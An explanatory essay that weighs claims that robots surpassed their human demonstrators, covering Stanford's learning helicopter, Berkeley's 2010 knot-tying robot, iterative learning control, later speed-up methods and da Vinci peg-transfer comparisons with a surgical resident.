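Oku's opinion partly makes up for the missing measurements. Abbeel and colleagues reported that he considered the computer's flying better than his demonstrations. In *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, newspaper reporter Oremus (2008) recorded Oku's broader concession that the helicopter now flew more smoothly and consistently than he could.

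The pilot was well qualified to judge because he alone knew directly what he had been trying to do in each demonstration, and he could notice faults in rhythm or smoothness that measurements of position error miss. His agreement that the computer flew better also carries weight because a skilled pilot has some reason to resist that conclusion.

However, the pilot had also built the project's helicopters, so the project's success was partly his own. He also knew which flights the computer had flown. Both accounts paraphrase him, so it is unclear what question he was answering. "Smoothly and consistently" describes only two qualities of good flying, and he may have had reservations about others.

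The researchers reported no contest and no scores from independent judges. They could quite easily have run a blind test, because they already had software that replayed recorded flights as animations. Experienced pilots could have scored a mixture of Oku's flights and the computer's without being told which was which. Oku could also have made new flights for the test, trying to win.

Outside experts praised the work for other reasons. Stanford's press release, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), quotes Eric Feron, an aerospace professor at Georgia Tech who had worked on autonomous helicopters. He called the range of manoeuvres by far the largest in the field and was even more impressed that the helicopter learned them by watching an expert. He did not compare its flying with Oku's. The 2008 paper also won the International Conference on Machine Learning's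 award for best application paper, which recognises the research rather than the aerobatics.

### Reliability, wind and clouds

The researchers made a weaker claim about reliability than about flight quality. In 2010 they wrote that their system appeared to be "nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the maneuvers performed". They based this on many successful flights and extensive simulation, but didn't give the number of flights or failures. They added that a record of successful flights is also the only guarantee of a human pilot's reliability.

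A controller can be better in a typical flight and still fail more often. If Oku's flips drift by a few metres but he almost never loses the helicopter, and the computer's flips are tidier but it occasionally needs rescuing, then who flies better depends on what the flight is for. For an airshow, one might prefer the computer, at least with a human standing by. The Stanford team always had a safety pilot, who held down a switch on his transmitter to let the computer's commands reach the helicopter and could take over by releasing the switch.

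Oremus described an occasion when the researchers needed this arrangement. Shifting clouds caused the tracking camera to lose sight of the helicopter, the computer beeped a warning, and the researchers took control and landed safely. He also noted that the system could not sense wind, so a sudden gust could throw the helicopter off course. The system could respond only after the gust had moved the helicopter.

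In other respects, the computer had better information than Oku. Onboard instruments measured the helicopter's acceleration and rotation 333 times a second, and the cameras measured its position five times a second. Oku had to judge its orientation by eye from the ground. The computer may have flown more consistently partly because of these sensors and partly because it could calculate a correction 20 times a second without tiring. The experiments did not separate these advantages from what it had learned by combining Oku's flights.

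### Chaos

In two cases, the helicopter did something fundamentally different from what the pilot had demonstrated for it. One was a maneuver called chaos, a series of spinning flips that the team built from demonstrations of ordinary flips.

The chaos maneuver is difficult because the right-hand stick tilts the helicopter relative to its nose. The researchers chose a spin of 320 degrees per second, which turns the nose full circle in about 1.1 seconds. The stick has to circle at the same rate to keep the helicopter flipping in the same direction as seen from the ground. The spin also made the helicopter's response too irregular for the team's usual controller.

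The redesigned controller plans the rotor's tilt relative to the ground, then converts each planned tilt into a command for the direction the nose is pointing at that moment. Each command stays fixed for a twentieth of a second, during which the helicopter turns 16 degrees. A command chosen for the starting direction would be off by 8 degrees on average, so the controller rotates each command by 8 degrees in advance.

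A program that copied Oku's stick movements during ordinary flips could not have produced these commands, because he never had to make them. The result is good evidence that a controller can use demonstrations for a task that was not demonstrated. But the engineers supplied the essential insight that the tilt of the rotor can be planned separately from the spin.

It also does not show that the computer outperformed Oku, who could fly chaos himself. The team's released recordings include examples he flew on 6 August 2008, but Abbeel and colleagues did not compare these with the computer's version. They wrote that in a really good chaos the helicopter's orientation should seem to change without ever repeating, but that human pilots often fall into a rhythm in which the spin and the flips become synchronised. They did not assess the computer's flight by this standard. A constant spin may not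 be the best way to meet it, because combined with steady flips it can produce a repeating pattern.

### Landing without engine power

The other case was autorotation, an emergency landing that uses energy stored in the rotor instead of engine power. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) presented the first controller to carry out both the descent and the landing autonomously.

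The researchers divided the manoeuvre into three phases. During the glide, the controller aims for a forward speed of 8 metres per second, a descent of 5 metres per second and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, all typical of Oku's glides. It begins the flare 9 metres above the ground, 1.8 seconds before the helicopter would hit the ground at that rate of descent. At half a metre, the controller levels the helicopter and lets it settle as the rotor slows.

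The rotor has little energy to spare. With the engine on, it turns at about 1,700 revolutions per minute (rpm). Its energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 1,150 rpm it has less than half as much. If the rotor slows too far before landing, the helicopter becomes hard or impossible to control.

The researchers derived a slowed flare from Oku's best demonstration, and it depended on the computer's ability to measure rotor speed more accurately than Oku could. A magnetic sensor on the rotor shaft let the computer hold that speed steady all the way down. In separate tests of long glides, it usually kept the speed within 30 revolutions per minute of the target. An exact copy of Oku's landing would have relied on judging height, which he did better than the computer even though it had a sonar unit.

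All 25 landings were gentle and none damaged the helicopter. The researchers plotted the rotor speed, height, forward speed and pitch for every landing, so readers can see how much the landings varied. Readers can't see this for the aerobatics, because the researchers plotted only single flights.

The 25 successful landings still do not show that the computer landed more safely than Oku, because the researchers did not report how often his landings succeeded. They are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If each landing had an independent 11 per cent chance of failing, 25 successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The tests were also easier than a real emergency, because the controller never had to detect an engine failure or cope with one in the middle of another manoeuvre. The helicopter began in a stable hover and flew forwards for two seconds before the researchers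 reduced the engine to idle, which disconnected it from the rotor.

### How the claim reached the public

The September 2008 press release compared the helicopter with Oku rather than with his recordings, saying it had learned to fly the routine "better—and more consistently—than Oku himself". The release did not mention measurements, or that Oku was the one who had judged the flights.

The release also described the difficulty of defining good flying. The researchers had decided that "flying well" meant whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. Taken literally, this definition would make it impossible to fly better than the expert, because any departure from what he did would count as a mistake. The claim that the helicopter outflew him makes sense only if the standard is what he was trying to do, and the release went on to explain that the program worked out the ideal trajectory he was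 seeking.

The Register's *Boffins produce aerobatic copycat-copter pilotware* (2008) repeated the sentence about Oku but attributed it to Stanford. Neither "copycat" in its headline nor the release's description of helicopters that "teach themselves to fly" is quite right, because the computer did more than copy but depended on people for the demonstrations, the advice and the controller's design.

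According to a later feature in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Coates and Abbeel had discovered that "even the most expert human pilot's" aerobatic routine contains errors. This widened the comparison again, since their paper had described their own expert pilot's flights without ranking him against other pilots. In the press release, Ng had treated the wider comparison as a goal. He said that people would need controllers that flew "maybe as well as the best human pilots in the world" before they could trust helicopters with critical work, and that Stanford's helicopters had taken a large step in that direction.

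## The 2010 knot-tying robot that ran faster than its human-guided motions

The Berkeley knot-tying claim is about speed, which is easier to measure than the quality of an aerobatic display and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how well the robot moved. The meaning of the result depends on whose time the researchers compared with the robot's.

Jur van den Berg, Stephen Miller and six colleagues, including Ken Goldberg and Pieter Abbeel, presented *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning* at a conference in Anchorage in May 2010. They wanted robotic assistants to take over tedious parts of an operation, such as suturing or holding tissue aside. According to Abbeel's slides, their robot had two arms, each with six degrees of freedom, enough to place an instrument at any position and angle within reach. The arms carried instrument tips from the da Vinci,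 a commercial robot that surgeons control from a console.

People first moved the robot's arms through a figure eight and a two-handed knot while a computer recorded the motion. A program then extracted one smooth target trajectory for each task. The robot ran each trajectory at gradually rising speeds, and a program corrected the commands between runs.

The smooth trajectory came from much the same procedure as the helicopter's, so it has the same weakness. If every demonstrator swings the thread in a wider loop than the knot needs, the wide loop stays in the target and the robot just runs it faster. *Online Trajectory Planning and Force Control for Automation of Surgical Tasks* (Osa, Sugita and Mitsuishi, 2017) later reused the helicopter procedure.

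### Correcting the commands after each run

A robot can't simply replay a recorded motion at ten times the speed. Following the same path n times faster multiplies every velocity by n and every acceleration by n², so moving 7 times faster takes 49 times the acceleration, and 10 times faster takes 100. The motors have to supply much larger forces, and the arm lags behind its commands or swings wide on curves.

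Iterative learning control deals with this by repeating one fixed motion and adjusting the commands after each run. Suresh and Atkeson (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control*, credit its introduction to Suguru Arimoto and colleagues, who in 1984 wrote of "bettering" a robot's operation. The simplest form of the update is:

u(next run) = u(this run) + gain × error

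Here u is the command for one moment of the motion, and the error is the target position at that moment minus the position the arm reached. Each moment's command gets its own correction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm should be 100 mm along a rail at a certain moment. The program commands 100 mm, but the arm lags by 10 mm and reaches only 90 mm. With a gain of 0.5, the next command is 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105 mm, and the arm reaches 95 mm. The error halves with each run until the researchers double the speed, which also doubles the lag in this example.

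| Run | Speed | Command (mm) | Arm reaches (mm) | Error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 100.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | Original | 105.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Original | 107.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Original | 108.8 | 98.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Doubled | 109.4 | 89.4 | 10.6 |
| 6 | Doubled | 114.7 | 94.7 | 5.3 |
| 7 | Doubled | 117.3 | 97.3 | 2.7 |

The jump in run 5 would have been 20 mm if the program had discarded its earlier corrections. Raising the speed in stages keeps these jumps smaller because each stage starts from commands that already compensate for much of the lag.

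A larger gain can correct the error faster, but it can also make the error grow. Each run multiplies the error by 1 − gain × response, where the response is how far the arm moves for each extra millimetre of command. The table assumes a response of 1. If the response were 2.5 and the gain 1, the multiplier would be −1.5, so the arm would overshoot and the error would grow by half with every run. With a gain of 0.5, the multiplier would be −0.25, and the error would shrink to a quarter of its size with every run.

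The method cancels only errors that recur. If the arm lags by 10 mm every time, the program learns to command 10 mm more, but if the arm is sometimes early and sometimes late, the last run's error is a poor predictor of the next run's. Combining demonstrations cancels human errors that vary but keeps those that recur. The Berkeley robot used both techniques, but neither corrected the demonstrators' shared habits or the arm's unpredictable errors.

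Suresh and Atkeson list further conditions for the method to work well. The goal must stay the same, the system must start each run in the same state, the outcome must be measurable, and the first attempt must already be fairly close. According to *Differentiable Iterative Learning Control for Black-Box Position-Commanded Manipulators* (2026), every correction also requires the physical robot to repeat the whole motion, and the early runs are inaccurate.

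The Berkeley version was more elaborate than the equation above. Yamane, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2026) write in *Refinement of Accelerated Demonstrations via Incremental Iterative Reference Learning Control* that it is based on the linear quadratic regulator, the method behind the helicopter's controller. They add that it assumes a linear response and does not account for tasks with a lot of contact, in which forces change abruptly when the robot touches something.

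In their own experiments, the researchers tested whether raising the speed in stages helps. An operator steered a robot arm with a hand controller that transmitted forces back to the hand. The arm wiped an arc off a flat whiteboard and another off a curved surface, and pushed a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 2 mm. To speed a recording up n times, the researchers kept every nth position and sent these to the arm at the original rate. They then corrected the motion either at the final speed only or in stages from twice to ten times the original speed, with the same total number of iterations. The staged version used three iterations at each speed and a gain of 0.4.

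This table shows the distance between the path at ten times the original speed and the demonstrated path, after dynamic time warping removes differences in timing. Lower values are better.

| Task | No correction | Corrected at final speed only | Corrected in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat whiteboard | 5.545 | 0.615 | 0.419 |
| Curved surface | 6.005 | 1.035 | 0.817 |
| Peg in hole | 0.634 | 0.156 | 0.085 |

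Most of the improvement came from correction, whether or not it was done in stages. Working in stages brought the path a further 22.5 per cent closer to the intended one on average across all tasks and speeds, although at three times the original speed it was slightly worse on two of the three tasks. Its more important advantage may be safety, since a large error on the first fast run can damage the robot or whatever it is touching.

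### Faster than whom?

Van den Berg and colleagues compared their robot with the best of the human-guided motions, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average. The result is also useful because people could guide the robot at a comfortable pace while teaching it, and it could then perform the motion far faster.

However, the abstract gives the robot's speed only as a multiple of the demonstrations' speed. It doesn't report times in seconds, tracking errors, or the number of demonstrations or failed runs, and it doesn't identify the people who guided the arms. A speedup of 7 to 10 times could reflect a very fast robot or very slow demonstrations.

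Demonstrating a knot by backdriving two robot arms would probably be slower than tying it by hand, because the person has to push the arms' weight, turn their motors and coordinate both instruments without feeling the thread. Abbeel's slides list two input devices for human control, so the laboratory had another way of steering the arms, but the abstract mentions only backdriven motions.

Recent work on teleoperation confirms that a robot interface slows people down, even with practice. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled operators with more than 100 hours of experience still could not move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. The paper attributes this to obstructed views, the missing sense of touch, equipment delays and the difference in shape between robot and human arms. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) also notes that experienced operators can move less smoothly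 through such an interface than by hand, and that they put precision and success ahead of speed. These observations concern newer equipment, but pushing two robot arms around in 2010 probably hampered people at least as much.

The Berkeley robot was 7 to 10 times as fast as the people guiding its arms, but its advantage over the same people at their normal pace depends on how much guiding the arms slowed them down. If they took 3 times as long as they would with their usual instruments, the robot is still 2.3 to 3.3 times as fast as their normal pace, but if they took 10 times as long, it has no advantage. To measure the slowdown, the researchers would have had to time the same people tying the same knot by hand or at a surgical console.

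Robots with similar ratios of this kind can differ greatly in actual speed, as two later cup-stacking experiments show. In *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot stacked three cups into a pyramid in an average of 14.7 seconds, 1.76 times as fast as in its teleoperated demonstrations. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot was 1.72 times as fast as a version trained with the usual timing, and it built the same pyramid in 3.5 seconds. The first robot took about four times as long as the second.

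The gain also varies widely on the figure eight, one of the two Berkeley tasks. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (2019) reports a program that learned to complete a figure eight in about 26 steps under one set of constraints and 32 under another. The demonstrations averaged 40, so the speed-up was only 1.3 to 1.5 times. These demonstrations may have left less time to save, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the later program was worse.

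The claim that the robot moved more smoothly than its human guides is less surprising than the claim that it moved faster, because the program smoothed the recordings before the robot ran them. The smoothness claim also depends on the measure. Engineers often use jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and running a path seven times faster multiplies its jerk by 7³, or 343. "Smoother" therefore probably refers to the shape of the path or to a measure that corrects for duration, such as the dimensionless jerk that Arachchige and colleagues use.

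The robot tied a knot and traced a figure eight. Suturing also includes driving a needle through tissue, so "superhuman" does not mean that the robot sutured faster than surgeons. The abstract does not identify any of the demonstrators as surgeons or mention timing a surgeon at normal work. Berkeley researchers did compare a robot with a surgeon in 2020, but the task was peg transfer.

Whether a knot holds depends on force as well as movement. Osa and colleagues note that a surgeon has to pull the thread hard enough to tighten the knot without breaking the thread. A robot that follows a path of positions pulls to the same place every time, so the tension depends on how much slack the thread has.

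### The robots were "blind"

Besides the robots' blindness and their dependence on fixed initial conditions, Abbeel's 2011 slides list limitations of the hardware.

The robots needed fixed conditions because iterative learning control produces a list of commands indexed by time, such as closing the left gripper 1.2 seconds after the start. If the thread lies a centimetre from its usual place, the gripper misses it and the robot carries on with the rest of the knot. Running faster also leaves an onlooker less time to intervene. Abbeel listed adapting to the environment as future work.

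Osa and colleagues took up this problem. They noted that the Berkeley system tied its knot faster than the demonstrations but did not generalise to new situations, which arise in every operation. Their own system learned how the path should change with the positions of the instruments and the thread. An expert demonstrated the looping motion nine times from different starting positions. The motion that grabs and pulls the thread also took nine demonstrations, with the stage holding the thread in a different place each time. For a new arrangement, the program calculates:

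new path = reference path + w₁ × deviation₁ + … + w₉ × deviation₉

Each deviation is the difference between one demonstration and the reference path. The weights w depend on how closely the new arrangement resembles the arrangement in each demonstration. The calculation is fast enough to repeat during the motion. While the robot was looping thread around an instrument, the researchers moved the instrument by about 5 centimetres. The program revised the path 205 times in under 11 seconds, and the robot completed the loop. While the robot tied a complete knot, with a camera tracking the stage, the program revised the path 372 times in about 20 seconds.

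The robot could adapt only within limits. Its planned paths became jerkier as the instruments moved further from the demonstrated positions, and demonstrations with little variety produced needlessly wavy paths. A system like this can use differences between demonstrations to learn how to respond to different situations, provided the researchers record the situation each time.

Osa and colleagues also taught their system how hard to press. An operator who could feel the contact force drew an instrument along a line on an object, imitating a cut with a surgical knife. The system learned the force together with the path. If the robot pressed harder or more gently than planned, the controller adjusted the robot's velocity to correct the force. These abilities and the Berkeley robot's speed-up address different problems, and a useful surgical assistant would need to solve both.

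Yamane and colleagues kept the high speed and added vision by using their fast, corrected motions as demonstrations for a second controller, which received camera images and force-sensor readings. It moved faster than the human operator had and inserted the peg in every trial, including at positions it had not been trained on.

### A knot thrown by hand

Suresh and Atkeson avoided the slow interface by recording a person's hand. They chose the flying knot, in which one hand flicks a hanging rope upwards, twists it into a loop, and makes the rope strike itself so that its end flips through the loop. The movement takes about a second or less. Cameras tracked the hand and 11 markers on the rope during a single demonstration.

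The researchers first had a robot arm follow the recorded hand motion at the person's own pace, as closely as its joints allowed. It failed to tie the knot with the demonstrator's rope for all four styles of demonstration. A human arm has different proportions from the robot's and can exceed the robot's limits on speed and acceleration.

The researchers then used iterative learning control to correct the rope's motion instead of the arm's. The program compared the rope's shape with the demonstration only at the moment the rope strikes itself, and used a simplified simulation of the rope to estimate how to change the arm's commands. Weighting errors equally throughout the motion failed, because the program reduced unimportant early errors at the expense of the rope's shape at the strike. The researchers chose to focus on the strike after studying instructional videos, so the robot received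 human advice about what matters, much as the helicopter did.

The robot learned to tie the knot within ten trials on each of seven ropes, including a chain and a length of rubber surgical tubing. It started each time from the same demonstration, which a person had given with only one of the ropes. A successful command worked all 40 times the researchers repeated it.

The commands were still specific to their conditions. Most needed a few more trials before they worked on a different rope, and in three combinations of ropes the robot failed to adapt within ten trials. Further learning after a success could also spoil the command, so the researchers stopped at the first knot. The experiment shows that a robot can achieve the result of a demonstration it cannot physically copy, but not that the robot outperformed the person, whose success rate the researchers do not report. They also made the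 robot's motion last as long as the demonstration, so it could not be faster.

### Speeding up robots that can see

Since 2025, many researchers have tried to make robots work faster than their demonstrations in tasks where objects can start in different places. Most of these robots use behavioural cloning with cameras, so they copy the operator's slow pace along with the actions.

Arachchige and colleagues explain that running such a controller faster makes the arm lag further behind its commands. The arm then reaches positions unlike those in the recordings, where the controller is more likely to make mistakes. The robot may also finish its current commands before the computer has worked out the next ones. Their system trains the controller on the positions the arm actually reached rather than those the operator commanded, follows these positions more closely, and slows down for intricate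 movements.

Guo and colleagues speed up some parts of the demonstrations more than others before training. To choose the parts, they first train an ordinary clone and have it propose many actions at each moment. If the proposals vary widely, as they do when the arm is crossing empty space, precision probably matters little and the program speeds up that part more. If they agree closely, the robot is probably grasping or inserting something. In a simulated task where one arm hands a cube to another, the original clone succeeded in 72 per cent of trials. Speeding up all parts of the demonstrations threefold reduced this to 47 per cent, while speeding them up selectively raised it to 81 per cent, and the robot finished slightly sooner.

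*VOLT* (2026) also found that speeding up the training data preserves success better than speeding up the finished controller. Other methods choose the speed by trial and error. *SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller on demonstrations at several speeds, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best pace. *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a second program to set the speed of an existing controller.

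The gains are smaller than the Berkeley ratio, and they vary by task:

| Source | Task | Time before | Time after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachchige and colleagues | Moving a can (simulated) | 5.5 s | 1.8 s | 97% | 92% |
| Arachchige and colleagues | "Square", a precision task (simulated) | 7.6 s | 6.4 s | 83% | 86% |
| Guo and colleagues | Sorting bottles | 56.8 s | 20.4 s | 29 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
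| Guo and colleagues | Disarming a toy bomb | 42.1 s | 26.3 s | 7 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

"Before" refers to a robot trained on the original demonstrations, not to a person. The times are averages, and those for simulated tasks include only successful attempts. Precise tasks can be sped up the least, as "Square" shows. Surgical knot tying is also precise, but the Berkeley robot always worked under the same conditions, which may partly explain how it could run so much faster.

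On physical robots, Arachchige and colleagues reached up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. The robot reached that speed when wiping a board, and succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A cruder speed-up method was slower but succeeded in nine. They suspect their tight tracking worked poorly during sustained contact. Speed can also change how objects behave, and in the simulated can task the robot sometimes threw the can out of its workspace.

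Guo and colleagues reported that faster robots often succeeded more frequently, perhaps because a shorter sequence of decisions gives errors less chance to compound. *RePace* (2026) later reported less favourable results from testing four ways of speeding up the same controller on three tasks, with 32 trials of each. The original controller succeeded in 69 of the 96 trials, and the version using Guo and colleagues' method succeeded in 58. *RePace*'s own method did best of the four, with 65 successes, and cut the average time for stacking cups from 41.6 to 21.4 seconds. Researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but none of the four methods matched the original controller's success rate on any task. A factory might accept a few more failures in return for twice the speed, but in an operation the harm from a failed knot could far outweigh the seconds saved.

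Some of the newest work aims to match human speed rather than beat it. *EgoSpeedUp* adjusts slow robot demonstrations to the tempo of people doing the same task with their hands. Moon and colleagues trained a program to predict how fast a person would move along a given path, partly from recordings of people holding the gripper themselves instead of steering a robot. They used it to change the timing of demonstrations without changing their paths.

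For the cup pyramid, the researchers retimed the demonstrations to match the pace of the fastest quarter. The robot succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. A robot trained only on the fastest quarter succeeded in nine, so the slower demonstrations contained useful information about how to stack cups. The controller uses the predicted human pace as an upper limit and slows down wherever the arm cannot keep up.

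## Surgical robots measured against surgeons since 2020

Berkeley's 2010 knot-tying robot was faster than the people who pushed its arms through the motion, but that is little evidence of how it compared with a surgeon at a console. Ten years later, Ken Goldberg's laboratory made that comparison on a simpler task. A surgical resident (a doctor in specialist training) steered the arms of a da Vinci robot over a board, and a program then moved the same arms over the same board.

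The task was peg transfer, an exercise from a training programme for surgeons who operate through small incisions. Six hollow triangular blocks start on pegs on one half of a board. The trainee lifts a block with one instrument, passes it to the other instrument and lowers it over a peg on the other half. The trainee moves all six blocks across and then back, making twelve transfers. On the board that Hwang and colleagues used, the hole in each block had a radius of 4.5 mm and each peg was 2.25 mm wide, so an instrument a few millimetres out of place would miss.

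They cited an older study in which residents who did well at peg transfer also did well in real operations. That study compared only people. Someone with steady hands and good depth perception is likely to be good at both, but a machine built to move blocks may be unable to do anything else, so its peg transfer score is not evidence that it could perform surgery.

### The resident beat the first version

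*Applying Depth-Sensing to Automated Surgical Manipulation with a da Vinci Robot* (Hwang, Seita and colleagues, 2020) described the laboratory's first attempt. A depth camera above the board measured the distance to each point in its view. A program located the blocks and pegs, chose where to grip each block, and sent the arm through a fixed series of movements without checking the arm's position along the way.

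The resident was Danyal Fer, one of the paper's authors. By the team's next comparison, he had three years of general surgery experience and had done more than 600 procedures. He was faster than the robot, taking 5.08 seconds per block to its 10.02 with one arm, and 3.45 seconds to its 5.72 with two arms working side by side and no handover. He also succeeded more often in both versions, although he made only 24 attempts at each.

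Most of the robot's failures happened as it lowered a block onto a peg. Fer's blocks sometimes caught on the pegs too, but he could see this, raise the block and try again.

The laboratory's next two systems matched human success rates but took about 1.5 and 2 times as long as a skilled operator. Only the slower system used demonstrations, from which it learned to guide the instrument by camera over the last part of each movement. These corrections took time, but they helped the system cope better when the researchers changed the instrument.

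### Learning from random motion

The da Vinci is difficult to automate because its motors move the instrument through long cables. The sensors are at the motors, so they do not detect when a cable has stretched or gone slack. Hwang and colleagues measured typical errors of about 6 to 16 degrees in the wrist joints. A person at the console can watch the instrument and adjust it until it is in the right place, but a program that sends the arm to a calculated position has to correct for the error in advance.

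The team trained a neural network to predict the instrument's actual position from the commands sent to the robot. They fixed six coloured spheres to the instrument so that the depth camera could measure its position, and recorded 2,809 pairs of commanded and actual positions in 24 minutes. The network also receives the previous five commands, because a joint's final position depends partly on how it was moving before. The robot no longer needs the spheres after training.

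To reach a target, the program begins with the target itself as the command. It then uses the network to predict where the arm would end up, and corrects the command:

new command = old command + rate × (target − predicted position)

The peg-transfer program repeats the calculation several times before the arm moves. Its correction has the same form as in iterative learning control but uses a predicted error, so the program can correct a movement that the arm has never made. The knot-tying robot had to run its whole motion to measure each error.

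To collect training data, a person steered the arms through random, continuous movements without blocks or pegs, and the robot replayed them with the spheres attached. The team had previously used jerky motions that resembled peg transfer, but networks trained on those were less accurate for other kinds of movement. Random motion worked about as well for peg transfer and did not limit the network to that task. By 2022, the team needed only 18 minutes of random motion.

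The recordings people supplied to the system were not demonstrations, because nobody in them was performing the task. The engineers set the order of the lifts, handovers and placements.

### Results against one resident

In December 2020, the team compared the new system with Fer and with an engineering student who had practised for an hour. Each attempted about 120 transfers in each of three versions of the task. The table gives the average time per transfer and the number of successes.

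| Version | Robot | Resident | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | 6.3 s, 120 of 120 | 4.8 s, 120 of 120 | 9.9 s, 112 of 117 |
| Two arms, no handover | 3.5 s, 118 of 120 | 4.5 s, 117 of 119 | 7.1 s, 118 of 119 |
| Two arms with handover | 8.1 s, 111 of 118 | 8.6 s, 109 of 117 | 10.8 s, 117 of 120 |

The third version is the standard training exercise and the hardest of the three. Hwang and colleagues based their claim of "superhuman" performance in both speed and success on it. The robot was half a second faster than Fer. It failed seven times and he failed eight, a difference far too small to show that the robot was more reliable. The student, a beginner, was slower than both but more successful, failing only three times.

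The robot most clearly outperformed Fer in the version without a handover, where it took 22 per cent less time with almost the same success rate, and most clearly underperformed with one arm, where it took 31 per cent longer.

Whether this was the first time a robot had outperformed a human in a surgery-related training task, as Goldberg and Hwang said, also depends on what counts as outperforming. As Hwang and colleagues had noted in their earlier paper, Rosen and Ma tested a simpler version of peg transfer in 2015, with one arm and three blocks. Their robot took 25 seconds and a human operator took 49, but the robot succeeded in 56 of 60 transfers and the human in all 60. Of the two robots, only the Berkeley one was faster than the human without being less successful.

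### Why the robot was faster

Calibration improved accuracy more than speed. The robot succeeded in 108 of 118 attempts at the handover version with the network's corrections, compared with 10 of 69 without them. Accuracy made high speed practical, because a fast arm that hits a peg can damage the instrument.

The team also optimised the motion. In each transfer, the block passes through four positions: on its first peg, lifted clear, above its new peg, and lowered into place. A program joins these positions with smooth curves and searches for the shortest duration that keeps every joint within its speed and acceleration limits. This cut the time per transfer from 7.0 to 6.3 seconds with one arm, but only from 8.3 to 8.1 seconds in the handover version. Even before optimisation, the robot was slightly faster than Fer at handovers.

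Much of the robot's advantage came from using both arms at once. One arm could pick up a block while the other placed one, which people do not usually do in this exercise. Adding a second arm without handovers reduced the robot's time from 6.3 to 3.5 seconds, but Fer's only from 4.8 to 4.5. With handovers, the robot was 29 per cent slower than with one arm, and Fer was about 80 per cent slower.

Fer and the robot also passed the block differently. Fer turned it so that the second gripper could take the opposite side. The robot held the same side with both grippers, which avoided a large turn of the wrist. Fer told the researchers that handovers needed time and care. All eight of his failures in that version happened during handovers, while all seven of the robot's happened when it placed the block.

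Part of the robot's lead may come from a better technique that surgeons could also use. They might be able to learn its handover, and perhaps some of the overlapping, but the researchers did not test this. A program that copied Fer perfectly would have kept his way of turning the blocks, averaged 8.6 seconds and failed as often as he did.

### From "Superhuman" to "Can Exceed"

In 2022 the team published a larger study of 3,384 single-block transfers, with nine volunteers and a surgical resident taking part. In the handover version, neither the robot nor the resident failed a transfer. The robot averaged 6.0 seconds per transfer and the resident 7.9.

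The later result is much stronger evidence on speed than the 2020 one. In the handover version of the task, the robot's lead over the resident grew from 6 per cent to 24 per cent, or about 23 seconds over twelve transfers, even though the resident had also improved since 2020. With one arm, the robot was still slightly slower than the resident.

The revised title dropped the word "superhuman" and stated that calibration with deep learning "Can Exceed Speed, Accuracy, and Consistency of Humans". This is an improvement because it specifies what the researchers measured, and "can" allows for the one-arm version, where the robot lost. "Accuracy" still overstates the result for the handover version, where the resident's record was perfect and the robot could only equal it. "Humans" is also a broad term for one resident and nine volunteers.

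### The resident's time depended on the blocks

Fer's results in the two 2020 papers show how much a human baseline can change with the equipment. The table gives his average time per transfer, with successes in brackets.

| Blocks | One arm | Two arms, no handover |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber, painted red | 5.08 s (23 of 24) | 3.45 s (20 of 24) |
| Rubber, unpainted | 4.61 s (120 of 120) | 2.71 s (117 of 122) |
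| 3D-printed, red | 4.8 s (120 of 120) | 4.5 s (117 of 119) |

On the printed blocks, the robot was faster with two arms than Fer, taking 3.5 seconds to his 4.5. In an earlier experiment with unpainted rubber blocks, the usual material for the exercise, Fer took 2.71 seconds and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Neither paper gives a time for the robot on those blocks, so it is unclear which would have been faster. The experiments also differed in other ways, and Fer may have chosen to work more carefully in the later one.

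Hwang and colleagues painted the board and blocks red because tissue at an operating site is often a fairly uniform red, and surgeons have to rely on small differences in colour, depth and texture. The paint, which was also sticky, removed colour cues that help a person, but a depth camera could still find the blocks by their shape. It made the task more realistic, but may also have made it harder for the surgeons than for the robot.

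Fer worked through the robot's console and saw the board through a stereo camera. Surgeons use the da Vinci this way, so Fer's setup is a fair baseline for robotic surgery. The test doesn't show how the robot compares with a surgeon holding ordinary laparoscopic instruments, or with one whose console corrects for slack cables.

### The Surgical Robot Transformer

In the peg-transfer work, engineers had to write out every stage of the task. This is much harder for soft tissue, which changes shape when an instrument touches it, and other researchers have gone back to learning from demonstrations. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a da Vinci robot by behavioural cloning. Their neural network receives images from a stereo camera above the work and a camera on each wrist, and outputs the next stretch of movement for both arms.

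The team, from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, also had to handle errors of as much as 5 centimetres in the da Vinci's measurements of its own position. They changed the kind of command the network produces instead of calibrating the arms. The network failed every trial of every task when it gave absolute positions, equivalent to "go to this point". It usually succeeded with relative movements, equivalent to "go 1 centimetre left of where you are now", because an error in the starting position largely cancels out.

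The researchers checked this explanation by recording a figure eight and replaying it after shifting the arms to one side. The tracking error rose from 0.6 mm to as much as 2.8 mm when the robot replayed absolute positions, but stayed at 0.9 mm or less when it replayed relative movements.

A single user recorded all the demonstrations from the console over several days:

| Task | Demonstrations | Successes |
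|---|---|---|
| Lifting the corner of a rubber "tissue" pad | 224 | 5 of 5, in each of two tests |
| Picking up a needle and passing it to the other arm | 250 | 9 of 9 |
| Tying a knot | 500 | 18 of 20 |

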